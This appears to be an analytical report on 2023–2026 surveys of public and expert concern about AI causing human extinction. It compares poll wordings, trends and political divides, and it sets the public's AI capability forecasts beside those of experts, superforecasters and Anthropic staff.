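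For the same reason, the poll can't show that the public is more worried than AI researchers. If a 10% chance counts as at least moderate, 47% of the researchers who answered AI Impacts' general question in 2023 fit the description in Politico's headline. If a 5% chance counts, at least half of them do.

The 17% who thought destruction almost certain were more pessimistic than most leaders in AI safety, whose median estimate at the February 2026 summit was 25% for extinction or disempowerment before 2100. Some of the 17% no doubt meant what they said. Others probably chose the strongest answer to register alarm, or clicked on it without much thought. Public First's wording, "one day", also set no deadline, so respondents could have been thinking of any century.

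Political loyalty made less difference than it does on many American issues. About 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, compared with about 60% of Trump voters. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 17% of each group thought destruction almost certain, and that nearly equal shares called the risk moderate. The gap came almost entirely from the answer "significant risk", which 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters chose.

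Public First also found that about half of respondents thought AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity believe it, while 26% thought the leaders were trying to make their products look more powerful or important. The suspicion expressed in response to Hubinger's post was therefore a minority view among the public.

The firm put the same questions on the same days to more than 2,000 people in each of Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), the share who saw at least a moderate risk ranged from 55% to 65% across the six countries, with the United States near the top at 63%. On average, 12% of respondents thought the destruction of humanity almost certain, which implies about 11% outside the United States. The share who saw a very low risk or none ranged from 22% in the United States to 33%. Americans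 were somewhat more alarmed than people elsewhere, but the differences were small, so the result doesn't depend on anything peculiar to American politics.

### Misuse or loss of control

In a poll released on 30 September, Quinnipiac asked US adults how concerned they were that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. Of those polled, 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. The 73% in the headline combines the first two groups. The wording makes it easy to count as concerned, because a respondent had only to be somewhat concerned about something that could potentially be a threat.

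Hubinger and Coxon were warning mainly about systems that nobody can control, and the 73% may not all have had that danger in mind. Quinnipiac also asked people to choose between two dangers, and 52% said they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. Another 2% volunteered that neither would happen, and 12% gave no opinion.

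Of the 73% of adults who were concerned about human survival, at most 33 percentage points can be people who chose autonomous agents. At least 40 points, more than half, must be people who feared human misuse more or didn't choose autonomous agents for some other reason. The share who both were concerned about survival and chose autonomous agents could be as small as 6% of adults, if all 27% who expressed no concern about survival chose autonomous agents. That is unlikely, but the published totals don't rule it out.

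However, the 33% is a poor measure of how many people fear losing control, because anyone who feared both dangers had to pick one. CBS News avoided this problem by asking about each danger separately, in a poll of 2,051 US adults that YouGov conducted from 16 to 18 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and even more worried about people using models to do harm. The two polls agree on which danger worries more people.

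Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac University, said of the poll's results that Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to do harm than about rogue AI. The results do not support the word "much", because respondents said only which danger worried them more, not by how much. Someone who found the two almost equally frightening counted the same as someone who thought rogue AI was a fantasy.

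Neither of these questions was about extinction. Quinnipiac's choice was about "harm to humanity" and the CBS questions were about harm to people, which could mean fraud, cyberattacks or a fatal accident. The spring YouGov survey shows how much the description of a danger matters. In it, 57% of respondents were very concerned about a decline of human oversight in decision-making, compared with 44% for the creation of harmful weapons and 39% for help with crime. These figures suggest that people worried more about losing control than about misuse, the reverse of the September result. But "a decline of human oversight" also describes a bank letting software decide who gets a loan, and many respondents may have had something like that in mind.

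Some of the 73% may also reflect general unease about AI. An earlier Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), released on 30 March, asked how concerned people were about AI without naming any danger, and 38% were very concerned and 42% somewhat concerned. Six months later, the same share were very concerned about the threat to human survival. The two polls had different respondents, so this doesn't prove that anyone answered both questions alike. But if people saw extinction as a separate and more remote danger, one would expect a lower figure for it, as YouGov found in the spring. In its survey, only 18% were very concerned about the end of the human race, fewer than for any of 15 other possible effects of AI. The next lowest figure was 37%, for the reinforcement of society's biases.

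### Whether concern rose

Quinnipiac's 73% in September is 28 points higher than YouGov's 45% in the spring. The warnings came between the two polls, but the polls also differed in their questions and answer options. YouGov asked about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", which is a much more definite event than a potential threat to survival. YouGov also offered "not sure" as an answer, and 18% chose it, while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer. Leaving out the undecided makes the figures about 55% for YouGov and 74% for Quinnipiac, which removes almost a third of the gap. The two polls can't show how much of the remaining gap was due to the warnings.

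Only a question repeated in the same words can show a change in opinion, and YouGov has the longest series on extinction. The table combines its polls from April 2023 (YouGov, 2023) and November 2023 (YouGov, 2023) with four later ones. The late 2024 figure comes from MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, and the 2025 figures come from YouGov (2025).

| Fieldwork | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned |
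|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 US adults | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 US adults | 43% |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 1,110 US adults | 36% |
| 5 to 7 March 2025 | 1,132 US adult citizens | 37% |
| 27 to 30 June 2025 | 1,112 US adult citizens | 43% |
| 31 March to 2 April 2026 | 1,099 US adult citizens | 45% |

Concern about extinction rose between early 2025 and the spring of 2026. The six-point increase from March to June 2025 is only just larger than chance would explain, since each poll has a margin of error of about four points. But the next poll supports it, and the eight-point rise over the full year is harder to attribute to chance. A journalist who started the series in March 2025 could accurately report that concern was rising.

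The trend looks different if it starts in April 2023, because concern fell and then returned to its initial level. The early polls are not perfectly comparable with the later ones, because each took place on a single day and covered all adults rather than only citizens. The later surveys were also long. In 2026, the extinction question followed others about deepfakes, lost jobs, conscious machines and deadly force, which may have made people more anxious or made extinction seem remote by comparison. Even so, nothing in the series suggests that more Americans worried about extinction in early 2026 than three years before, despite the progress in AI in between.

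General opinion of AI also worsened during the recent rise in concern about extinction. In the same YouGov polls, the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 40% in March 2025 to 47% in June, and was 46% in the spring of 2026. Some of the extra concern about extinction may reflect this more negative view. The feelings people reported about AI changed less. YouGov (2025) found in March 2025 that 54% were "cautious" about advances in AI and 47% "concerned", and both figures were the same a year later.

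In September 2026, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that 61% of liberals were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity, up from 42% in 2023. The share of conservatives who were concerned barely changed, from 45% to 44%. If liberals make up a quarter of adults, their change would raise the national figure by nearly five points, unless moderates became less concerned. This is the best evidence that overall concern now exceeds its 2023 level. But comparing 2023 with 2026 can't show how much of the change followed Coxon's post, and there is reason to think that much of it came earlier.

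Pew Research Center repeatedly asks a more general question, whether people feel more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Its *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports that the share of liberal Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 45% in 2023 to 63% in June 2026. This increase was almost the same as the one YouGov found on extinction, and it had already happened three months before the September warnings. Among conservative Republicans, the share fell by 14 points over the same period. These changes largely cancelled each other out in the national figure, which was 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in 2026.

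Two other pollsters repeated general questions about AI shortly before and after the warnings, and neither found much change. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% of people in Quinnipiac's March poll expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025. In September, the figure was 53%. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. That was the highest share since Reuters/Ipsos first asked the question in March, but a three-point change could be due to chance in samples of about this size. Someone could also become much more worried about extinction without changing their answer to either question, because both are about AI's effects on society or daily life.

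YouGov drew a stronger conclusion from its 18 to 21 September poll for The Economist, published as *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The poll found the same political divide, with 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious. But "the risks of AI" covers everything from lost jobs to extinction, so concern about them could rise without concern about survival rising.

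It is also unclear how far the extinction question measures feelings about AI in particular. Early in 2026, YouGov asked about the possibility that "a technology" would end the human race, and 41% were concerned. A few weeks or months later, 45% were concerned about AI doing so. Since AI is a technology, the broader question should logically draw at least as much concern. The difference could be chance, but the similarity suggests that some people react more to the mention of human extinction than to its cause. In 2023, YouGov found that one American in ten was at least somewhat concerned about all nine possible causes of extinction it listed, including an alien invasion. These people raise the level of concern in every poll, but they can't account for a rise between polls unless their number grows.

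In October, the polling centre AP-NORC found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). The question did not mention survival. Americans had been turning against AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres well before they heard the argument about extinction, and any of those concerns would be reason enough to want AI development to slow down.

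## Where surveys find the public indifferent

The September 2026 polls asked people about the danger directly. Surveys find far less interest when people have to bring it up themselves or choose between AI and other threats. In December 2022, about 7% of Americans named AI when the Existential Risk Observatory asked what could cause human extinction. In April 2023, 4% picked it from a list by Rethink Priorities as the most likely cause. After the November 2026 midterm elections, a Republican pollster found that 1% of people had based their votes on AI. But the Observatory's figure has since risen to 34%, so some of the evidence for indifference is out of date.

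### Naming AI without a prompt

The Existential Risk Observatory has published five results from surveys that ask people for three possible causes of human extinction. It counts how many people mention AI, robots or computers. Each survey has about 300 participants from the Prolific pool, all of them adults living in the United States who speak fluent English. The margins of error in the table assume random samples of 300.

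| Survey | Share naming AI | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | 3 points |
| April 2023 | 12% | 4 points |
| April 2024 | 15% | 4 points |
| December 2025 | 24% | 5 points |
| 2026 | 34% | 5 points |

The small rise between April 2023 and April 2024 could be chance, but the two rises since then are too large to be chance. The Observatory suspects that faster progress in AI and a "rogue AI summer", with heavy media coverage, caused the latest rise.

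The level of concern is less certain than the direction of change. The Observatory calls its method rough and does not think the 34% means much by itself. It says some participants contradict themselves or don't take the questions seriously. A reader of an earlier Observatory study also warned that Prolific's American members are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. The Observatory describes no adjustment for this. YouGov found that concern about extinction rose among liberals after 2023 and hardly changed among conservatives, so a sample with too many liberals could exaggerate both the rise and the level.

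Rethink Priorities put a nearly identical question to 1,452 adults in Great Britain between 31 July and 2 August 2024. It also recruited through Prolific, but weighted the answers by age, ethnicity, gender, region, education and vote. A language model sorted the written answers into categories, and the researchers checked its work. They estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI. YouGov had asked Britons in 2023 to choose up to three threats from a list, which makes a comparison possible:

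| Threat | Named without a prompt (2024) | Chosen from YouGov's list (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear war or weapons | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

Most threats did worse on YouGov's list than in Rethink Priorities' open survey, probably because YouGov's respondents chose about two threats on average and Rethink Priorities' respondents nearly always gave three. But AI did almost twice as well on the list. Nuclear weapons also did better on the list, but many people in the open survey just wrote "war", which the researchers counted separately.

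Rethink Priorities suggests two explanations for the result on AI. People may never have thought of AI as a cause of extinction but find it plausible once they see it on a list. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly, in which case open recall questions understate how many people have it in mind. The think tank's American survey of April 2023 weakly supports the second explanation. Elsey and Moss asked respondents how many other Americans thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years. The average guess was 18%, but only 9% of respondents said they thought so themselves. Respondents could have hidden their own opinion while attributing it to others, or they could have guessed badly, and Elsey and Moss could not tell which.

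The limit of three answers also keeps AI off people's lists. When readers of the Existential Risk Observatory's December 2025 results raised this objection, the author replied that the limit would rarely matter, because most people consider extinction almost absurd and few have three other serious candidates. But in the British survey, 1,302 of the 1,452 respondents gave exactly three threats. They may not have taken all three seriously, but someone who had written down climate change, nuclear war and a pandemic had no room for AI. Voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, were less likely than left-wing voters to mention climate change and tended to be the most likely to mention AI. Rethink Priorities thinks they may simply have had an answer left to give.

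Even experts can look indifferent when a survey asks an open-ended question. Only about 3% of the AI researchers in UCL's 2024 survey named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI.

### Choosing AI over other threats

A ranking question is a harder test of public concern about AI, because respondents choose AI only if they think it is more likely than every other threat to cause extinction. On 14 April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 US adults which of five threats was most likely to cause human extinction. An estimated 42% of the population would have chosen nuclear war, with climate change second. An estimated 8% would have chosen pandemics, and AI came last at 4%, behind asteroid impacts.

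In the same survey, an estimated 22% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years, so more people took the danger seriously than the 4% who chose AI. Even if all of that 4% were among the 22%, more than four-fifths of the larger group must have chosen another cause or given none. They could have thought extinction from AI fairly likely but extinction from nuclear war more likely.

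The party differences show the same effect of competition. About 6% of Republicans chose AI, compared with 3% of Democrats, and Elsey and Moss suggest that this was partly because fewer Republicans chose climate change. By September 2026, YouGov was finding much more concern about extinction from AI among liberals than among conservatives. Opinion may have shifted in between, but a ranking question could have shown Republicans ahead even if both parties were equally worried about AI.

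### Everyday worry

In the April 2023 survey, an estimated 72% of US adults worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives, and fewer than 10% worried a lot or more. Elsey and Moss warn that a headline saying a large share of people are "very concerned" may lead readers to imagine "broad, active emotional engagement", which these answers do not support.

The researchers repeated the question with 4,890 US adults between July and September 2024 (Elsey and Moss, 2024, *Pulse 2024*). This time 19% did not worry at all and 41% worried only a little, a combined 60%, down from 72%. Another 27% worried a fair amount, 11% a lot and 3% nearly all the time. The same survey asked people how far they agreed with three positions on AI. They agreed most strongly that advanced AI could become a significant danger to humanity and that this called for measures such as research, regulation or pauses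 in development. Many Americans therefore accepted that the danger was real but gave it little thought from day to day.

The worry question covers every harm from AI, so even the 14% who worried a lot or nearly all the time may not have been thinking about extinction. In the 2023 data, people who expected AI to do more harm than good were much more likely to worry, and this expectation predicted worry better than a belief that AI might cause extinction. Elsey and Moss suggest that people can picture losing a job more easily than the end of humanity, and can spend time planning for job loss. Expecting more harm than good may also predict worry better because it covers a wider range of fears.

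The 2023 survey also did not measure how much people worried about anything else, so it is hard to say that the 72% figure shows low concern. Most people probably don't worry much about nuclear war on an ordinary day, although it topped the list of likely causes of extinction.

### AI in the 2026 elections

When surveys ask Americans to name the country's most important problem, AI usually ranks below ordinary political issues. AP's *Americans are exceptionally anxious about their political system, new Gallup polling shows* (2026) reports that about a third of Americans named politics and government in Gallup polling between March and October 2025, and about a third of younger Americans named the economy or the cost of living. According to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters on election day in November 2026 said the economy was the most important issue and about three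 in ten said the state of democracy, which left about three in ten for all other issues, including immigration, health care and AI.

After the election, the Republican polling company Cygnal asked voters what had driven their vote. AI came last, at 1%, Cygnal's founder Brent Buchanan said at an event described in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). That share is lower than the 6% of voters who put AI among their top two issues in The Argument's poll a few months earlier, but voters can rank an issue second without basing their vote on it.

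On the same day, opponents of development won 40 of 41 local votes on data centres, the large buildings that house the computers AI runs on. When Cygnal asked its respondents which industries the Democrats should crack down on, they placed AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. The 1% therefore means that hardly anyone chose a candidate mainly because of AI. Voters still had opinions about the industry, and they vote differently when AI or its infrastructure is the only question on the ballot.

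However, the campaign against data centres was not about extinction. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* describes a survey of 1,000 US adults in August 2026, in which 65% opposed data centres in their communities. When the researchers asked people to give reasons in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of water or electricity. Another 13% expressed broad distrust of AI and its industry. Any fear of extinction would most naturally fall into that last group, along with other reasons for distrusting technology companies.

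Americans became more opposed to nearby data centres in 2026 without becoming more pessimistic about AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which interviewed many of the same people twice, opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over the next ten years was about 40% both times.

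### Why people rejected the CAIS statement

Low rankings do not reveal what people think of the argument about extinction, but their reasons for disagreeing with it do. After finding that 26% of Americans disagreed with the CAIS statement, Rethink Priorities showed it to a new sample of 1,101 and asked them to explain their answers. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, researchers sorted the comments of the 342 people who disagreed, allowing more than one reason per comment:

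| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| People will control AI | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 3% |

The most common objection was about priorities. The statement prompted it by mentioning pandemics and nuclear war, and many people rejected the comparison. One wrote that AI was "not nuclear war bad". But respondents also brought up climate change, which the statement does not mention. People younger than the median age of 30 were more likely to object on these grounds (43%) than older people (28%). Some of those who objected might well support action on AI if it were not ranked with nuclear war.

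Outright disbelief that AI would cause extinction was less common. The 23% who expressed it were about 7% of the whole sample, which also included people who agreed with the statement or had no opinion. More people will have held this view without writing it down, because the researchers counted only what a comment explicitly said. Some who rejected extinction were still concerned about other AI risks, including one who saw much more danger in governments using AI on their own people.

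People who answered "not yet" often thought the limits of current systems were reason enough not to worry. One recalled writing a school or college paper about the dangers of AI in 1984 and noted that nothing had happened in the 39 years since. Few explained why there would be time to respond once AI became dangerous, though they may have assumed there would be. This objection depends more than the others on the state of the technology, and these people were judging the AI of 2023, so some may since have changed their minds.

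The sample was unweighted, and people are not always aware of the real reasons for their opinions. Someone who dislikes alarming predictions may cite climate change because it is a respectable objection, and would cite something else if climate change were solved. Still, the comments are hard to reconcile with simple apathy, because most of these people had a view about where AI ranked among the world's problems. They ranked it lower than the CAIS signatories did.

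### Opinions formed on the spot

Political scientists studied how people answer unfamiliar questions long before pollsters asked about AI. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Philip Converse examined interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many switched sides on policy questions between interviews, in no particular direction. Their answers on whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business fitted a population in which a minority held firm opinions and everyone else answered at random. Converse concluded that many people had no real opinion on such subjects and answered because an interviewer asked.

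John Zaller offered a more generous explanation in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He argued that most people have a mix of half-formed, partly conflicting thoughts about an issue, and base their answer to a survey question on whichever come to mind first. Recent news, the wording of the question and the questions before it all affect which thoughts those are. The answer is sincere, but it could have been different on another day or with a different question.

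Zaller's theory explains how someone can be concerned when asked and never raise the subject. A question about AI ending the human race may remind them of a film, a news report about a scientist's warning, and an unsettling conversation with a chatbot, so they sincerely answer "somewhat concerned". A question about the country's biggest problem reminds the same person of the price of food. Most of their limited attention goes to matters that already affect them or that they can do something about, and extinction from AI is neither for most people.

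The two theories predict different results when researchers question the same people again. If most people were answering at random, their earlier answers would be only weakly related to their later ones. In the Annenberg survey, 1,241 people were interviewed in both early and mid-2026, and their two answers about AI's impact on the country had a correlation of 0.64, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. The correlation for how often they used AI was 0.66. Americans' general outlook on AI is therefore far from random, and was about as consistent over four months as their reports of their own AI use.

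The survey did not ask about extinction, on which opinions are probably less firm. The Observatory found that many participants gave a percentage chance of extinction from AI, sometimes a high one, even though nothing else they wrote suggested they saw such a risk. In its early experiments with 500 Americans and Dutch people, a single article or video led 40% of participants on average to add AI to their list of threats or move it up. Participants answered again straight afterwards and could easily guess what the researchers hoped to find, but people with settled views on what might end humanity would still be unlikely to change them so easily.

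### Already worried, or still undecided

Those who believe that the public is already worried rely mostly on closed questions. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that encourages people to work on reducing extinction risks, discussed YouGov's April 2023 poll in *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought*. It suggested that if 46% of Americans were concerned, people warning about AI might no longer need to worry so much about sounding like science fiction. *Polls and surveys*, by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, collects similar results, including a poll in which 64% of Americans said that superhuman AI should not be built until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be built.

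The 46% is hard to take at face value because the same poll found considerable concern about several other causes of extinction, some of which 80,000 Hours considered far-fetched. For example, 80,000 Hours cited an estimate of about one in a million for the chance that an asteroid wipes out humanity. If the answers about asteroids show only that people find the end of the world alarming, some of the answers about AI must show the same.

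Elsey and Moss cautiously take the other side. They called their 2023 results preliminary and said that more work was needed to make sure that such questions measured real attitudes and not "pseudo-opinions". But they also had some evidence of real attitudes. An estimated 51% of Americans supported a pause on some AI research and 25% opposed one, even though the question mentioned that some technology leaders disagreed with the idea. YouGov had found 58% to 61% in favour with different wordings. A preference that persists despite a counterargument and several changes of wording is more than a reflexive answer, but people can favour caution about AI for reasons other than extinction.

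YouGov found that 46% of respondents were concerned about extinction in April 2023 and 45% in spring 2026, but these similar totals do not show that individuals' opinions were stable. A thousand people answering by coin toss would also produce nearly the same total each time. If half of the concerned people had switched places with people who were previously unconcerned, the total would be just as steady. Only repeated interviews with the same people could show whether the 45% are mostly those who were concerned before.

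The evidence best fits a public that leans fairly consistently towards caution but has not thought much about extinction in particular. That description was more accurate in 2023 than it is now. Between YouGov's first poll and the spring of 2026, the level of concern people reported when asked hardly changed, while the share who named AI without a prompt in the Observatory's surveys doubled from 12% in April 2023 to 24% in December 2025. One plausible reason is that many people who now think of AI unprompted would already have said they were concerned if a pollster had asked.

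People who want the public to worry about AI disagree about how much further awareness has to rise. One reader told the Observatory that, with a quarter of Americans listing AI among their top three threats, the work of raising awareness was nearly done. The Observatory had been more cautious when it published the figure, and thought majority support for regulation aimed specifically at extinction was still unlikely. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which tested messages about AI and found extinction the least effective theme, argues that when the public pays little attention to an issue, institutions and well-connected interests decide the policy. On that view, a large majority who express concern only when polled would have little influence over what governments do about AI.

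## Surveys that put the same question to experts and the public

Most comparisons of experts with the public use separate surveys that worded their questions differently. A few organisations have asked both groups identical questions, and neither group was consistently more worried. The public is more pessimistic about AI's overall effect on the country, while experts think a deadly accident or attack is more likely than the public does. The two groups hardly differ on misinformation. The main studies don't ask about extinction itself, and their closest question is about a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity.

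### Pew's comparison

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a Pew Research Center study, compared the views of 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts. The adults belonged to Pew's randomly recruited panel and answered between 12 and 18 August 2024, while the experts answered between 14 August and 31 October.

No complete list of American AI experts exists, so Pew made its own. It collected the names of authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024, then found email addresses for those who lived in the United States. Participants had to confirm that they lived in the country and that their work or research related to AI. The conferences covered business, policy, social science and ethics as well as technical research, so these experts are a broader group than the AI researchers in the AI Impacts surveys. Pew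 couldn't weight their answers because nobody knows the make-up of the profession, and it warns that the results represent only the experts who replied.

More experts (56%) than members of the public (17%) expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. When Pew asked about the growing use of AI in daily life, 15% of experts and 51% of the public were more concerned than excited, while 47% of experts and 11% of the public were more excited than concerned. The remaining 38% of each group leaned neither way or gave no answer. Experts were also more likely than the public to expect a positive effect on medical care (84% compared with 44%) and the economy (69% compared with 21%). Futurism's *Ordinary People Fear AI* takes these last two comparisons from a later Stanford University report.

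The expert sample was mostly male, which explains a little of the difference between experts and the public. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. The overall figure was 56%, so about three-quarters of the experts must have been men. With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been about 50%, still almost three times the public's figure. Even female experts were more hopeful than men in the public, 22% of whom expected a positive effect.

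The gap shrinks or disappears when the question names a particular harm. Among experts, 70% were highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI, compared with 66% of the public, and 55% of each group were highly concerned about biased decisions. Job losses were an exception, with 25% of experts and 56% of the public highly concerned. The two groups also had similar views on regulation. About six in ten adults and 56% of experts worried more that the government would do too little than that it would go too far.

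Campaigners and companies could easily misuse the 15% figure. It is the share of experts who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and it doesn't measure how many of them take extinction seriously. Many of the optimists in the 2023 AI Impacts survey took that risk seriously.

### Forecasts of deadly events

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asks experts and the public for probabilities instead of feelings. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced the institute's monthly survey of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. The institute puts the same questions to about 60 superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, and to about 1,400 members of the American public. The public group consists mostly of people who were especially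 engaged in earlier studies, and it is weighted to match the population.

In a survey for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public how likely AI was to cause an event by the end of 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The median expert put the probability at 62% and the median superforecaster at 70%. The public's figure was 35%.

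The threshold is low enough that one airliner crash caused by an AI system would probably meet it, as would a cyberattack that did enough damage without hurting anybody. Forecasters most often expected AI errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks, followed by military systems, and none of these requires an AI that has escaped human control.

Experts also thought that such an event, if it happened at all, had an even chance of happening by 2035. Combining the two medians gives a probability of about 31% by 2035. This figure is rough because the medians may belong to different people, but it suggests that experts considered the event almost as likely within a decade as the public did within 25 years.

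The same panel was more hopeful than the public about AI as a whole. A few weeks earlier, between 20 April and 11 May, the institute had asked about AI's overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public predicted a positive impact. The superforecasters were the most optimistic of the three groups about AI's impact on the country, but they also gave the highest odds to a deadly or very costly event. These views are compatible, because a person can expect AI to cure diseases and make most people richer while also expecting it to bring down a power grid at some point in 25 years.

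The expert figure of 57.5% is almost the same as Pew's 56%, but the public's 42.0% is far above Pew's 17%. Growing enthusiasm probably doesn't explain the difference, since other polls found that opinion of AI stayed flat or worsened between 2024 and 2026. The institute's public group is probably unusual. People who keep volunteering for surveys about the future may well be more interested in technology than most people, and weighting by age or education wouldn't correct for that. Differences in the answer options could also have contributed. The gap between experts and the public was 39 points in Pew's study and about 16 in the institute's, so its size depends a good deal on which members of the public take part.

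The institute's most severe question was about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert's answer depended on how quickly AI improves by 2030:

- If progress is slow, and AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, the probability is 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100.
- If progress is rapid, and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks, the probability is 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100.

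The median expert gave a 15% probability of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause by 2100 if progress is rapid. The institute also calculated AI's share of each person's estimate of the total risk. The median share was about two-thirds in the rapid scenario and 30% in the slow one.

The institute's report on these forecasts gives no figure for the public, although a comparison would matter most on this question. An AI catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity by 2050 would also count as an event that killed 50 people, for which the public's figure was 35%. If respondents were consistent, the public's median for the catastrophe could be anything from almost zero to 35%.

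The public's median for a catastrophe could easily be higher than the experts'. In a 2023 Rethink Priorities survey, Americans' median estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction was 15%. If the institute's public group gave even a 10% probability to a catastrophe by 2050, that would be twice the experts' median in the rapid scenario, even though the group was much less pessimistic than the experts about the smaller event. The institute collected extinction estimates from a public sample in connection with its 2022 forecasting tournament, but those answers depended heavily on the response format.

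The experts' 10% is also easy to misquote, because it applies only if progress is rapid. Their overall estimate presumably lies between 2% and 10%, depending on how likely they think each scenario is. The panel's early results don't reliably show those likelihoods. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that one question asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of progress, but the institute's report treated the answers as the probability of rapid progress. Someone certain that 30% of the panel would choose "rapid" should have answered 30%, even if they personally thought rapid progress almost impossible.

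### Forecasts of what AI will be able to do

Experts in the panel expect faster AI progress than the public does. In the spring of 2026, the institute asked about a test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The test measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete, counted in the hours a human expert would need. The median expert thought a model would succeed at 80% of eight-hour tasks by 2030. The median superforecaster said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037.

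Yet all three groups gave similar forecasts for the end of 2026. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, compared with a record of 1.5 hours when the survey began. On 8 May 2026, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year and was close to the other two.

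The public expects at least one milestone sooner than experts do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the public's median date for at least three companies with five or fewer employees to be worth $10 billion each was the end of 2031, and the experts' was the end of 2032. The answer depends partly on investors' enthusiasm, though, and a company could reach that value before its technology had accomplished much.

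Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,980 US adults with 1,334 of the company's staff, and similarly found that the two groups agreed about the present but disagreed about the future. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed the adults from 11 to 23 August 2026, and Anthropic polled its staff from 9 to 12 August. Both groups said when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. The tasks ranged from routine emails to a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel prize.

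About a quarter of Anthropic staff and a similar share of US adults thought AI could already design, carry out and publish a scientific study, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*. But nine in ten staff thought it could do so by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. Similarly, 91% of staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Depending on the task, between 19% and 40% of the public thought AI would never be able to do it, compared with at most 2% of staff.

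The public's answers are less certain than these percentages suggest. A Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), explains that the adults came from an opt-in panel and could answer "don't know", which 12% to 21% did, depending on the question. The analysts left those people out. Including them would lower the 39% to between 31% and 34%. Staff could skip a question but could not answer "don't know". When Morning Consult repeated the survey with 7,613 adults from 17 to 24 September, during the wave of warnings about extinction, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery had risen to 44%. The increase is too large to be due to chance, but the share was still far lower than among staff.

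The two groups also expected very different effects on work. On average, staff thought AI would be able to do 75% of their own work by 2030, while US workers said 28%. Most staff expected US unemployment to exceed 12% by then, while most workers expected 8% or less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*. The rate at the time was 4.2%, so many workers may still have expected a substantial rise.

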